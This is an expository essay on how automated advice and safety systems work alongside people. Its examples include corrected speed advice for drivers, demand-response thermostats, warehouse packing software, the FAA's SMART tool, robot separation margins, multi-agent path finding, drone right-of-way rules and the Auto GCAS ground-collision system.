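The original base policy had trained on a reward equal to the advised car's own speed, which taught it to tailgate. For the correction, Hasan and colleagues changed the reward to something like

reward = average over all cars of (w₁ × speed − w₂ × gap) − w₃ × change in advice

The last term discourages sudden jumps. The gap term is meant to prevent tailgating, but it can't have had any effect in the tests, which used a one-lane ring road. If gaps are measured as distances, as they are elsewhere in the paper, they always add up to the same total on a ring. Any improvement from the new reward must have come from counting everyone's speed and penalizing jumps.

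They trained a correction instead of a whole new policy because policies that started from nothing crashed in early training and took days longer.

The method for inferring habits comes from an earlier version of the system, described in *PeRP* (Hasan, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2023). *PeRP* simulated five kinds of driver, who either matched the advised speed or drove 2.5 or 5 meters per second above or below it. A network called a variational autoencoder was trained to compress a stretch of driving into a short code and reconstruct the driving from that code. Because drivers' habits affect how they drive, the code has to capture those habits, and nobody needs to label the drivers in advance. In use, the system keeps only the half of the network that produces the code. The earlier version improved average speed in simulation by 4 to 22 percent over the methods it was compared with.

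The correction exaggerates the advice to offset the driver's deviation from it. If the base policy chooses 8 meters per second and the driver always goes 2.5 below the advised speed, the system can get 8 by advising 10.5. The 2023 reward directly encourages this, because it penalizes any difference between the driver's actual speed and the base policy's choice.

If a driver usually goes slower than advised, a system can reach its target speed by inflating the number it gives her, but this is questionable as advice. She may be going slowly because the road is wet or her brakes are worn, and the system treats her judgment as an error to cancel. If she finds out that the numbers are inflated, she has a reason to discount them further. She might also follow the advice exactly one day, or a friend who borrows the car might. Any advised speed should therefore be safe for someone who follows it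 exactly, even if the system predicts that the driver won't.

### What sixteen drivers did with it

Both the simulation and the human study used 40 cars on a ring about 640 meters around, and only one car received advice. The table shows the advised car's average speed in meters per second for each length of time the advice stayed fixed.

| Setting | Advice | 5 seconds | 7 seconds | 10 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
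| Simulated driver | Base policy | 7.29 | 6.98 | 6.39 |
| Simulated driver | With correction | 7.86 | 7.71 | 7.62 |
| Simulated driver | With personalized correction | 7.70 | 7.55 | 7.80 |
| Human driver | Base policy | 6.33 | 5.55 | 5.01 |
| Human driver | With correction | 7.31 | 6.88 | 6.75 |
| Human driver | With personalized correction | 6.52 | 6.72 | 7.05 |

Correcting the advice clearly made the car faster. Hasan and colleagues report improvements of up to 20 percent in simulation and 40 percent with people, on a measure that subtracts the logarithm of the speed variation from the average speed. Doubling the variation lowers this measure by only 0.3 points, so it almost entirely reflects speed. In simulation, the advised car's speed varied more with the correction than without it, at every setting. It varied least when the system just recommended a constant 8.65 meters per second,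 though the average speed was then only 6.54. The greater variation is a significant weakness in a method meant to remove stop-and-go waves. However, the variation covers the whole run, including the time it took to break up the wave, and in the paper's sample runs the cars' speeds did converge by the end.

Personalization added little. It beat the plain correction only when the advice lasted 10 seconds, and the human study found the same pattern. Even telling the system a simulated driver's true habits did not help much. When advice lasted 7 seconds, this version averaged 7.05 meters per second, compared with 7.71 for the plain correction. Hasan and colleagues suggest that the system already learns enough from the car's speed. Chance may also play a part, because they trained five policies of each type and tested only the best. Training on a wide range of late and inexact drivers seems to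 bring most of the benefit without profiling anyone.

The human study had 16 participants with an average age of 23, who each drove nine trials of up to five minutes in a simulator without knowing which version they were using. The researchers told them to try their best to follow the advice unless it seemed unsafe, so the results show how well people can follow advice when asked to, but not how many would follow it in everyday driving. Every trial included advice, so the results also don't show whether bad advice was better than none.

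The participants' comments on the advice are at least as useful as their speeds. They found the advice much easier to use when it changed less often. Average usability scores, out of 100, were between 45 and 48 for 5-second instructions and between 65 and 73 for 10-second ones. Jumps of more than 10 miles per hour in the advised speed made them want to ignore the system altogether. They would also have preferred to hear "speed up" or "slow down" instead of an exact number.

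Some participants also had trouble with advice to drive at a slow, steady speed. One said, "I feel like I was the one who was making this congestion." Another drove faster than advised because the recommended speed felt too slow. On a real road, a driver who follows such advice has to put up with honking from the drivers behind her, who get most of the benefit. This may be a bigger obstacle to compliance than reaction time, but the driver model leaves it out.

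### Householders and their thermostats

In a demand-response event, a utility cuts electricity use when demand is high, for example by raising the temperature setting on thousands of air conditioners for a few hours. Householders can usually press a button to restore the setting.

A large field experiment on everyday thermostat use suggests that many people will ignore the advice. For *The Human Perils of Scaling Smart Technologies*, Brandon, Clapp and colleagues (2022) installed smart thermostats in randomly selected homes and tracked energy use for 18 months. They found little evidence in more than 16 million electricity and gas readings that the thermostats saved energy. Records of almost four million thermostat events, including people's own adjustments, suggest that this was because people changed the efficient settings, which engineering estimates had assumed they would leave alone.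 The experiment covered everyday use, so it doesn't show how often people would override a utility's temporary thermostat changes, which are shorter and often come with a payment.

The share of people who override an event is also a poor guide to how much of the power reduction is lost. Suppose 10,000 homes have air conditioners that normally average 2 kilowatts each, and an event halves this. Full compliance would save 10 megawatts. If 5 percent of the homes still taking part override every hour, 18 percent will have done so by the end of a four-hour event. Most of those homes took part for a while before overriding, so the average loss over the event is only 9 percent of the 10 megawatts.

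The loss is larger at the end of the event. A house that has warmed up needs extra cooling, so its air conditioner may run at its full 3 kilowatts for an hour after the override. The 420 homes that overrode in the last hour are then using more power than if there had been no event. The saving falls to about 7.8 megawatts, a loss of 22 percent. If demand peaks late in the afternoon, this is the saving that matters, and the utility would need almost 12,900 homes to be sure of 10 megawatts at that point.

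Duration matters more if discomfort builds up. Suppose the hourly override rate starts at 2 percent and doubles each hour. A two-hour event then loses 6 percent of homes, and a four-hour event loses 27 percent. A utility with plenty of homes could split them into two groups and ask each group to save power for two hours, although only half the homes would be saving power at any time.

Air conditioners use more power on a very hot day, so each home that takes part saves more, but its occupants also have more reason to quit. They are all hot at the same time, so this is the same kind of shared error as with the 420 drivers on the side road. A utility that estimates its override rate from mild afternoons will probably be short of power on a very hot one, when a shortage does the most harm.

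Advance notice lets people cool the house beforehand or decide not to take part. It could therefore increase refusals and still help the utility, because a refusal the evening before leaves time to find the power elsewhere. Counting early refusals and mid-event overrides together would hide this benefit.

### Packers who choose a different box

In *Predicting Human Discretion to Adjust Algorithmic Prescription* (2022), Sun, Zhang, Hu and Van Mieghem studied packers at warehouses of the Chinese company Alibaba. To minimize wasted space, software told each packer which box to use and how to arrange the items in it. Packers departed from these instructions for 5.8 percent of packages, and packing took longer when they did.

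The paper distinguishes two reasons packers departed from the software's instructions. In some cases, the packer had information the software lacked and found a better solution. For example, someone holding a winter coat can feel how far it will compress. In others, the packer switched to a larger box because the instructions were too complicated to follow exactly or because they didn't want to spend time on a tight fit. The packer's choice of box could therefore be better or worse than the software's, and we can't tell which from the overall delay, because even a packer who chooses correctly loses time by reading one instruction and then doing something else.

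Sun and colleagues trained a model to predict which packages packers would move to a larger box, and changed the instructions for those packages in advance. They then randomly assigned orders to the old or the new algorithm. Among the targeted packages, the share that packers moved to a larger box fell from 29.5 to 23.8 percent, and average packing time fell by 4.5 percent.

This randomized experiment is the best evidence in this section that planning for departures from advice works, because it studied people doing their normal jobs. The gain is modest, though. Packers still overruled the new algorithm on almost a quarter of the targeted packages. Larger boxes also use more cardboard and truck space, so a company has to weigh that against the time saved.

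Predicting what people will do without asking why is risky. If packers choose large boxes because they are in a hurry, an algorithm that learns from them will start recommending large boxes and stop collecting data on whether smaller ones would have worked. A company could guard against this by keeping the original instruction for a small random share of packages and by measuring good and bad overrides separately. When packers are right to override the software because it has the wrong dimensions for a coat, it would be better to correct the dimensions.

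### Several options for a grid engineer

All of these systems offer one recommendation at a time. GridOptions, the control-room tool from the first section, offers several, with evidence for and against each. According to Leyli-abadi and colleagues, it finds them with quality-diversity optimization, which searches for good plans that differ from each other, rather than for the single best plan as an ordinary optimizer does.

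The engineer from the first section has 12 minutes to choose a remedy for an overloaded line. An ordinary tool might recommend rerouting power through a certain substation. If she knows that a repair crew is working there, she has to reject the advice and search for another remedy herself in the time left. With GridOptions, the next plan on the list might be to reduce a power plant's output, which costs more but avoids the substation. She can act on what she knows about the crew and still use one of the tool's plans.

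According to Leyli-abadi and colleagues, this reduces both over-reliance, where people accept bad advice, and under-reliance, where they reject good advice. That is plausible, because an engineer who only has to click "accept" can easily stop checking, and one who has seen a few bad recommendations may reject all of them. But comparing options takes time, and a tired engineer could just pick the top one. To find out whether a list helps, a grid company would have to plant errors in the evidence during training exercises and compare how often engineers notice them with a list and with a single recommendation.

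A list also influences people through what it omits. If the search leaves out cutting power to a large factory, the engineer may not think of it either, so she should be able to add her own plan and have the tool evaluate it the same way. The paper also describes a proposal by Marot and colleagues for an assistant that raises an alarm in advance when it has low confidence in its own actions. The alarm would help most when the list is least reliable, as long as it sounds before the engineer has to decide.

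### The FAA's planning tool

On September 21, 2026, the Federal Aviation Administration began using an AI tool called SMART (Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories) in the airspace around Washington's three main airports. The tool is advisory and does not control aircraft. *FAA Launches AI-Supported Air Traffic Tool* (Ryan, 2026) reports that it combines about 200 streams of data, including weather, flight paths and controller staffing, to find likely congestion hours or days ahead. The FAA's fact sheet, *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)*, calls it a planning layer that helps the agency and airlines agree on routes and departure times before flights leave.

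In *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide*, Ryan (2026) describes how a recommendation passes through several groups of people. Specialists in Washington analyze the AI system's output and send scheduling recommendations to the agency's command center in Warrenton, Virginia. The center then sends its own recommendations to individual air traffic facilities, where local managers decide whether to use them.

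Accounts differ on whether local controllers or their managers can decline a plan. Slashdot's *FAA Expands AI Advice to Manage Air Traffic Congestion* (2026), quoting an Ars Technica report, gives the choice to the controllers. The difference matters when a controller thinks a plan will overload her sector but her manager has already accepted it. The local facility can decline in both accounts, and controllers remain responsible for keeping aircraft apart whatever the plan is.

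By November 10, the agency had credited the tool with a part in 180 reroutes. By its figures, each one saved 10 minutes and just under 80 gallons of fuel on average. That comes to about 30 hours of flying time in total, from fewer than four reroutes a day. The figures don't include how many recommendations the specialists or the facilities rejected, so they can't show whether people are using their right to refuse. If a facility accepts every recommendation, the tool may be excellent, or the staff may have stopped checking it.

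On the same day, the agency announced that it was extending SMART to all 22 of its en route centers, which handle aircraft between airports. It did so 50 days after the launch, although it had planned a 90-day evaluation. In October, more than two dozen members of Congress had asked the agency to suspend the rollout. According to *Lawmakers Seek Pause on FAA AI Tool* (Ryan, 2026), they wanted to know how the tool performs in severe weather and equipment outages, how the agency trained controllers, and who would be responsible if a recommendation contributed to an accident. The November announcement did not answer their questions about testing and training.

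The danger is limited because the tool operates long before takeoff, several people can stop a bad plan, and controllers would still separate the aircraft if nobody stopped it. The more likely harm is that a plan sends too much traffic into one sector and overloads its controllers. Who is held responsible also affects how freely people can decline the tool's advice. If a manager has to explain every delay that follows a refusal but nobody asks about problems that follow an acceptance, the safest choice for her career is to accept.

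### When advice becomes pressure

Advice leaves people free to the extent that they can refuse it without ending up worse off than if nobody had given it. Defaults, pay and monitoring can each make this standard hard to meet.

A default enrolls people unless they object. *Default Effects and Follow-On Behaviour* (Fowlie, Wolfram and colleagues, 2021) measured the effect of defaults in a randomized trial of electricity prices that rose at times of high demand. About a fifth of households joined when they had to sign up, whereas more than nine in ten stayed when the utility enrolled them automatically. More than 70 percent of households would therefore stay in the program if enrolled but would not choose to join it.

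Defenders of defaults can point out that these households could leave at any time, and that they cut their electricity use when the price rose, so they were not simply unaware of the program. Critics can reply that failing to object is weak evidence of consent, especially from people who don't read letters from their utility. Both are right, and which point matters more depends on how much harm a mistake can do and how easy it is to leave. A default seems fair when a mistake means a slightly warm afternoon and the person can end it by pressing a button. It is much harder to defend if leaving requires a phone call during working hours, or if someone in the house has a medical condition that heat makes worse.

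Payment passes the test if it is a true bonus. A utility that pays $5 for each event leaves a household that refuses no worse off. If the utility first raises everyone's bill by $5 and then refunds those who take part, joining is still worth $5 more than refusing, but refusing now costs money. Even a true bonus puts more pressure on people who need it. A poor family may sit through a dangerously hot afternoon for a sum that its neighbors would ignore. Withdrawing the offer would only make that family poorer, so the utility should keep the payment and limit how hot the house can get.

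Monitoring is the hardest of the three to notice, because the advice itself doesn't change. Alibaba's packers could use a different box from the one the software recommended, but if managers ranked them by how closely they followed the software, a packer who knew the box was wrong might use it anyway. The company would then lose useful departures from the advice. Leyli-abadi and colleagues suggest that AI systems could show operators patterns in their own decisions, to make them aware of their biases. This could help an engineer if only she sees the patterns, but if her supervisor sees them too, they become a performance review. Insurers would be just as interested in records of how a driver responds to speed advice, and since the personalized correction barely outperformed the plain one, there is little reason to create those records.

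Some pressure may still be justified when refusing harms other people. If too many households override on the hottest day of the year, the grid operator may have to cut power to whole neighborhoods, including homes that took part. Paying households more for that day would be reasonable, and some programs have gone further and removed the opt-out. A utility that can't manage without those homes should ask openly and in advance for the right to remove the opt-out, and pay for it, instead of calling the program voluntary and making the override button hard to find.

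## Keeping people and machines apart in warehouses and airspace

A worker who steps in front of a moving robot has no time to read and follow advice. Her safety depends on a separation margin, the distance or time that a system keeps free between a machine and a person to allow for unexpected movements. A wider margin is safer but leaves less floor space or airspace for everything else.

### How much space a robot needs to stop

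Safety standards for robots that work near people include a rule called speed and separation monitoring. It comes from a technical specification, ISO/TS 15066, whose content is now part of the industrial-robot standard ISO 10218-2, according to IBF Solutions. As *Safe physical HRI* (2019) explains, the robot must stay far enough away to stop before it can touch someone who is walking toward it:

S = v_h × (t_r + t_s) + v_r × t_r + S_s + C + Z

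Here v_h is the person's speed (1.6 meters per second by default) and v_r is the robot's. The robot takes t_r seconds to react and t_s seconds to stop, and S_s is how far it travels while braking. C is how far a hand or arm can reach into the sensor's field before the sensor detects it. Z covers errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot.

Suppose a warehouse robot reacts in 0.2 seconds and brakes at 2 meters per second squared, and C and Z add up to 0.2 meters. If robots can approach a worker from any side, the margin is a circle around her.

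| Robot's speed | Person's travel | Robot's travel | Total with errors | Area of the circle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m/s | 1.12 m | 0.45 m | 1.77 m | 10 m² |
| 2 m/s | 1.92 m | 1.40 m | 3.52 m | 39 m² |
| 3 m/s | 2.72 m | 2.85 m | 5.77 m | 105 m² |

Doubling the robot's speed from 1 to 2 meters per second roughly doubles the separation distance and quadruples the floor area that must stay empty. At the lowest speed, most of the distance allows for the worker's walking, so a robot that reacts and brakes faster can save a lot of space without driving more slowly.

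Published separation distances depend heavily on these assumptions. *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (2021) calculates 0.236 meters, excluding most sensor errors, for a robot arm that moves at 5 meters per second, reacts in 4 milliseconds and stops in 100 milliseconds. That looks too low, because it allows 5 centimeters for braking, and an arm that slows steadily from that speed in 100 milliseconds travels 25 centimeters. Using that braking distance would raise the total to about 0.44 meters. *Vision-Based Safety System for Barrierless Human-Robot Collaboration* (2022) calculates about 0.8 meters, including sensor errors, for a smaller arm moving at a tenth of the speed.

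The rule also works in reverse. Given the current distance S, it sets the highest speed at which the robot may approach, as in *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025). If a is how hard the robot brakes and E is the sum of the errors, solving for the speed gives

v_max = √(v_h² + (a × t_r)² + 2a(S − E)) − a × t_r − v_h

The warehouse robot may approach a person at 1.73 meters per second from 3 meters away and at 0.43 from 1 meter away. Within 0.52 meters it must stop. *A Safety-Aware Kinodynamic Architecture for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2021) describes a simpler version with three zones, which many factories use. The robot runs at full speed while the person is in the green zone, slows when she enters the yellow zone, and stops when she enters the red one.

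The standards also permit contact if the robot moves slowly enough to transfer little energy. The permitted speed depends on the robot's mass, so this option suits a light arm better than a drive unit carrying a loaded shelf.

### Vests and keep-out zones on Amazon's floors

An Amazon vice president told TechCrunch in 2019 that, before the company introduced its vest, workers marked the grid cells where they would be working and the traffic planner sent robots around them. This protected a worker only inside the cells she had marked. If she noticed a second toy two aisles over, she would have to leave those cells to reach it. The vest moves the protected zone with her and adds to the robots' own obstacle detection.

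A moving zone reduces throughput only slightly in open storage. On a floor with 20,000 travel cells of one square meter each, blocking the whole 39-square-meter circle from the table adds about 0.3 percentage points to the throughput loss, by Stinson's formula. Amazon describes a site in California where 25 to 30 people per shift wear the vest. If 30 of them were on the floor at once and their circles didn't overlap, the extra loss would be about 8 points. Near the stations, a single circle covering 39 of 1,000 queue cells would add almost 3 points, so it is better to slow the robots down there, which shrinks the circle, than to clear a wide area.

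Evidence that these measures reduce injuries is weaker. Amazon reports that in 2022 its robotic sites had lower rates of recordable injuries, and of injuries that caused missed work, than its other sites. But in 2020 the nonprofit newsroom Reveal, using internal company records, found that serious injuries were more than 50 percent more common at the robotic warehouses between 2016 and 2019.

The two comparisons cover different years and kinds of injury, so both could be right. Neither separates collisions with robots from strains caused by lifting or repetitive movement. Robots can reduce strains by saving people from walking and bending, or increase them by bringing items faster, so neither comparison can show whether the vest works. Showing that would require Amazon to publish how often robots come too close to people with and without the vest.

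### Planning routes for a whole fleet

The coordinator also has to keep the robots from hitting each other while they avoid the worker. Multi-agent path finding is the problem of planning routes for many machines so that none collide. In the usual version, the floor is a grid, and at each time step a robot moves to a neighboring cell or waits. Two robots may not occupy the same cell at once or swap cells. *AI Buzzwords Explained* (2017) points out that storage takes up most of a warehouse, which leaves corridors too narrow for two loaded robots to pass.

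Finding the best plan is computationally hard, and the time needed can grow exponentially. A popular method called conflict-based search goes through these steps:

1. Plan the shortest route for each robot as if the others weren't there.
2. Find the first conflict, such as robots A and B both entering a cell at step 12.
3. Make two copies of the plan. One bars A from that cell at step 12, and the other bars B.
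4. In each copy, replan only the robot with the new restriction.
5. Take the cheapest copy made so far and return to step 2, until no conflicts remain.

Faster versions can produce plans that are longer than the best one, for example by up to 50 percent. A warehouse also gets new orders all the time, so a complete plan would soon be out of date. *Lifelong Multi-Agent Path Finding in Large-Scale Warehouses* (Li, Tinka and colleagues, 2020), a paper from the University of Southern California and Amazon Robotics, describes a method that resolves only the conflicts within a limited time ahead and then replans. In simulation, the method handled up to 1,000 robots, enough to fill 38.9 percent of the open cells.

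### Leaving room for delays

These plans assume that every robot is on time, but a robot that stops for a person is late to every remaining cell on its route. A k-robust plan stays free of collisions even if each robot is delayed by up to k time steps. The planner does this by keeping each cell empty for at least k steps after a robot leaves it (Lodigiani, Basilico and Amigoni, 2023, *Robust Multi-Agent Pickup and Delivery with Delays*).

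A buffer slows traffic more when the floor is busy. In a one-way aisle with no buffer, a robot can enter each cell at every step. With a buffer of k steps, a robot can enter only every k + 1 steps, so k = 2 cuts the aisle's maximum traffic to a third. In a quiet aisle, the buffer would cause little delay because the cells would mostly have been empty during that time anyway. This may explain why accounts of the method differ. Lodigiani and colleagues report far fewer replans with little or no loss of efficiency, while *Introducing Delays in Multi-Agent Path Finding* (2023) describes robust planning as computationally demanding and overly conservative.

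Delays caused by people are often too long for this approach. In the simulations for *CARVS*, the planner for warehouses with human pickers, each handover between a robot and a person took 10 steps. A 10-step buffer would cut an aisle's capacity to an eleventh. Li and colleagues tested Lodigiani and colleagues' planner with no buffer (k = 0), because they had no reliable way to choose k and larger values sharply reduced performance. Even then, with 100 robots the planner finished only two tasks, because it could rarely replan within the one second allowed.

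Retiming robots' moves often takes less computation than replanning their routes. *A Holistic Architecture for Monitoring and Optimization of Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding* (2025) describes methods that record the order in which robots enter each place and then adjust the timing as the plan runs. If robot A is due at a junction before robot B but stops for a worker, B waits. This keeps the two from colliding, but the robots behind B may have to wait too.

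*CARVS* tries to keep such a queue from spreading. If a robot can't reach its goal, the planner sends it to a waiting point where it won't split the map into disconnected parts. Robots in each other's way can also trade tasks before they pick anything up. With the largest fleet on one real warehouse layout, these and other changes reduced planning timeouts, which stop the whole fleet, by about 91 percent compared with sending each robot to the nearest task.

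### Routes around people who follow no plan

The coordinator knows a robot's route even when the robot is delayed, but it doesn't know where a person will walk. *Multi-Agent Path Finding Among Dynamic Uncontrollable Agents with Statistical Safety Guarantees* (Strawn, Phan and colleagues, 2025) combines conflict-based search with conformal prediction, which sets a margin from recorded forecast errors. The planner predicts each person's path, marks every cell within the margin around the predicted path as occupied, and makes only the robots give way.

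In tests that allowed a 5 percent chance of failure, ten robots that kept replanning collided with people in 1, 3 and 4 of 100 runs when there were one, three and five people, respectively. Treating people as fixed obstacles at their current positions led to fewer collisions on average but lower throughput, because robots got stuck.

A 5 percent limit is acceptable for a video game, one of the settings tested, but not for a warehouse. Each run lasted 100 steps, so at one second per step, 4 failures in 100 runs would mean a run with a collision about every 42 minutes. The simulated people also walked the shortest path to their goals and ignored the robots, which made them more predictable than real workers. The method can reduce how often robots have to brake for people, but the robots would still need brakes.

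Heuer, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Conflict Mitigation in Shared Environments using Flow-Aware Multi-Agent Path Finding*, don't track individuals at all. They use past recordings to map the directions in which people usually walk, then charge robots extra for going against the flow:

cost of a move = 1 + flow cost, where the flow cost is between 0 and 1

A planner can count a robot's move against heavy foot traffic as two moves, so the robot takes a detour if it is short enough. On a map with rooms and 200 robots, this cut conflicts with people by 55 percent, from 23.5 to 10.5 per time step, when people moved between fixed areas, but by only 23 percent when they moved between random places. Throughput barely changed in either case, though planning often took several times as long on other maps. The planner also reduced conflicts with people's recorded paths in a shopping mall.

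In a simulated warehouse where people walked both ways along the aisles, the method made no difference, because there was no regular flow to learn. It worked well once Heuer and colleagues made people use each aisle in one direction only. This makes workers more predictable to the coordinator, but they have to walk farther. *Overview* (2017), a survey of path finding for real-world uses, suggests restricting the robots instead. Its planner favors routes along fixed "highways" between the shelves, partly because consistent robot movement is safer for people nearby.

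A coordinator can also close part of the floor and keep the rest running. *No Need to Stop the Fleet* (Ogorelysheva, Howar and Chen, 2026) simulates 15 robots on a grid of 50 by 50 cells with a small closed area, or dead zone. Robots heading for the zone either enter it and stop or go around it.

A detour changes when a robot reaches each later cell, so the robot could collide with another. If the ring around the zone has P cells, a detouring robot can end up as far as P cells from its planned position. Two such robots can close a gap of 2P cells, but the paper proves that robots never collide if their planned positions are always at least 2P + 1 cells apart. This spacing is 17 cells for a one-cell zone, where P is 8, and 33 cells for a three-by-three zone.

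| Response to the closed area | Jobs finished, 1-cell zone | Jobs finished, 3-by-3 zone |
|---|---|---|
| All robots stop | about 50 | about 50 |
| Affected robots drive in and stop | about 210 | about 210 |
| Detour, spacing of 2P + 1 | 74 | 38 |
| Detour, spacing of P + 1 | 120 | 75 |
| Detour, spacing of P/2 | 160 | 125 |

The loosest spacing led to collisions between robots in 3 percent of runs with 25 robots, and the other two to none.

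The option that finished the most jobs would be the worst for a worker, because it sends robots into the area where she is standing. That option makes sense for a spill or a broken robot, the cases the paper addresses. The guaranteed spacing protects her, but it restricts the fleet all day, even when nobody is on the floor.

Stopping everything is also less wasteful than the table suggests, because the simulated stop never ended. A fleet with normal spacing finishes about 210 jobs, so it could stop for almost two thirds of the time and still finish as many as the fleet with guaranteed spacing. An emergency stop is therefore better for short visits. The proof also covers only one fixed zone, while a worker in a vest creates a new one every few steps.

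### Drones and aircraft that broadcast no position

A fleet of airplanes can't stop in midair when someone unexpectedly enters the airspace. The problem is most pressing at low altitude, where drones increasingly share space with small airplanes and helicopters. Under current US rules, a drone pilot generally has to keep the drone in sight or get a waiver for the specific operation. The Federal Aviation Administration's proposed Part 108 would make flights beyond the pilot's sight routine, which should help with deliveries, inspections and emergency response, according to CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight*.

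The rule was still not final on December 3, 2026. *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the White House's regulatory office had been reviewing the rule since July 10 and that the legal deadline was December 7. DroneXL (2026) reports that the FAA had already missed a February 1 deadline set by an executive order, and calls right-of-way the most contested part of the proposal.

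Many aircraft broadcast their position by radio with equipment called ADS-B Out. Under the proposal, a crewed aircraft that broadcasts neither this signal nor an approved alternative would in some circumstances have to yield to a drone. This would not apply to aircraft arriving at or leaving airports and heliports, or to any aircraft in the controlled airspace around busier airports (classes B and C) or over the most densely populated areas.

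Detect-and-avoid, the ability of a drone to notice other aircraft and keep clear of them, explains why drone companies want this change. The distance at which a drone has to notice an approaching airplane is roughly

detection distance = closing speed × (time to detect and decide + time to get clear)

Suppose an airplane flying at 50 meters per second and a drone flying at 25 approach each other head-on, and the drone needs 5 seconds to choose a maneuver and 10 to move out of the way. It must detect the airplane at least 1,125 meters away. That is easy if the airplane broadcasts its position. Otherwise the drone needs a camera, radar or microphone that works at that distance in every direction, which adds weight and cost to every drone. Equipping the remaining airplanes to broadcast might be cheaper overall, and losing priority gives their owners a reason to do it.

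But a pilot can't yield to a drone she hasn't seen. If she spots the small drone 300 meters ahead, she has 4 seconds before they meet. The drone carries nobody, but a collision could kill her. NBAA, the US business aviation association, recommended that all airspace users be electronically visible, and its members were especially worried about giving drones priority over crewed aircraft. The FAA reopened the comment period in January 2026, asking mainly about right-of-way and detect-and-avoid, according to Crowell & Moring's *FAA Invites Fresh Input on Expansive Drone Rule*. Ryan adds that a later report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, found gaps in the FAA's planning for collision avoidance between drones and crewed aircraft.

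The pilots have the stronger argument. The formula for robots increases the margin when a person's position is uncertain, but the proposed rule gives less protection to the aircraft whose positions are least certain. Requiring all aircraft to broadcast would be a fairer way to get the same benefit, though it would not cover those whose transmitters have failed. A drone that detects an airplane that is not broadcasting should move away from it regardless of who has priority, just as a robot must not hit a worker who has broken a site rule.

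### U-space and conformance monitoring

Under Europe's U-space rules, which have applied since January 2023, a country can designate a block of airspace where drone operators must use shared digital services, including flight authorization and traffic information. To deal with silent aircraft, the rules require pilots of crewed aircraft who enter this airspace without air traffic control service to make themselves electronically visible. Where controllers manage the crewed traffic, they can temporarily close part of the block to drones. The closed area works much like the moving zone around a worker's vest, except that a controller decides where it goes.

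Each country also decides whether a block needs conformance monitoring, a service that compares a drone's actual path with its authorized one and raises an alert when the drone strays beyond a set limit. The limit is hard to choose because widening it reduces false alerts but leaves room for fewer drones. Suppose a drone's sideways error has a standard deviation of 15 meters and the service checks it every second. If the errors were independent, a limit of 30 meters on either side would produce about 164 false alerts an hour. A limit of 60 meters would produce only about one every four hours, but half as many drones would fit side by side. In practice, errors last for several seconds, so there would be fewer separate alerts, but the trade-off is the same.

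When conformance monitoring detects that a drone has strayed from its filed plan, the coordinator should stop relying on that plan and keep other aircraft away from everywhere the drone could reach. Conformance monitoring can't help with a crewed aircraft that never filed a plan, because there is nothing to compare its path with.

### Fixed margins and margins that adapt

The separation formula normally assumes that everyone walks toward the robot at 1.6 meters per second. A system that measures a person's actual movement can often use a smaller margin. If a worker is standing still, the margin around a robot moving at 2 meters per second falls from 3.52 to 1.60 meters, and the circular area it covers shrinks from 39 to 8 square meters. Standards have begun to allow for this. Drives and Controls reports that the 2024 edition of ISO 13855 added dynamic distances, for both known and unknown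 directions of approach.

If a robot keeps a smaller safety margin around a person who is standing still, that margin is safe only if she stays still. The robot needs 1.2 seconds to stop, and she could walk 1.9 meters in that time. An adaptive margin is therefore most likely to fail with erratic people, who most need its protection.

A fixed margin is also easier to learn and check, because a company can paint it on the floor and an inspector can measure it. This matters to workers who can't see the robots coming. One Amazon worker told Fortune that hearing the robots without seeing them was "a little nerve-racking at first." If the stopping distance changed with the software's confidence in its forecast, she couldn't be sure how close a robot would come. With a variable distance, some workers might also discover that moving erratically makes the robots keep farther away.

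Designers can get most of the benefits of both fixed margins and forecasts by using them at different distances. They should always set the fixed margin, the distance from a person at which a robot must stop, on the assumption that she may start walking toward the robot, whatever she is doing now. Farther out, the coordinator can use forecasts to decide which robots to slow down or reroute, since a wrong forecast there only causes delay. Slowing the robots early also reduces the fixed margin, from 3.52 to 1.77 meters if their speed drops from 2 meters per second to 1.

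The same division would work for drones, which would use forecasts to plan routes but keep a fixed minimum distance from crewed aircraft. A drone cannot respond to an aircraft that broadcasts nothing until its own sensors detect it, so the range of those sensors should limit how fast the drone may fly.

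## Automatic interventions and human overrides

When a person has used up the safety margin and is still heading for a collision, a system can either warn them or take over. The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) takes over when a fighter jet is about to hit the ground, flies it clear, and then returns control to the pilot.

### A fighter jet that takes over at the last moment

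A pilot in a hard turn can black out or lose track of which way is up. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, a page by one of the system's developers, attributes 75 percent of F-16 pilot deaths to flying an undamaged aircraft into the ground. Niedober, Ho and colleagues (2014), in *Influence of Cultural, Organizational and Automation Factors on Human-Automation Trust*, describe how the system works:

1. It locates the aircraft on a digital map of the terrain.
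2. It projects the aircraft's path ahead.
3. It uses the map to work out the height of the ground near that path.
4. It compares the two to see whether a collision is imminent.
5. If so, it rolls the wings level, pulls up at 5 g, and returns control once the danger has passed.

Shapiro's *Point of Recovery* lists the designers' three goals in order of priority. First, the system must do no harm, so it may not lose control of the aircraft or exceed the limits of the aircraft or pilot. Second, it must not impede the pilot, who still has to fly low, fight and keep close formation. Third, it must avoid collisions.

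This order determines which goal takes priority when they conflict. A system that put preventing collisions first would pull up early and keep interrupting pilots who were flying low on purpose. Pilots would then switch it off, as many had done with earlier warning systems. *Nuisance-free Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design* (2025) also counts the pilot's ability to intervene as part of doing no harm, so the human override ranks above preventing a crash.

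Test pilots flew toward terrain and pulled up when they reached the limit of their comfort, to help determine how late the system should act. Their anxiety ratings afterward showed whether they had pulled up sooner or later than they intended. The engineers concluded that pilots would accept an automatic recovery if it began no more than 1.5 seconds before the last moment at which a hard pull-up would still clear the ground. A jet diving at 200 meters per second covers 300 meters in that time. This margin also has to cover any errors in the map, the aircraft's measured position and the predicted maneuver.

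The system acts so late that a crash is nearly certain by then, a likelihood well above any reasonable threshold for intervening. Its record is also easier to interpret because few of the pilots it rescued could have saved themselves. Shapiro describes a student who blacked out in a turn of more than 8 g and fell from an altitude of over three miles to under 4,400 feet. He was less than four seconds from hitting the ground when the jet recovered. According to Lockheed Martin, he woke during the maneuver and pulled up harder himself.

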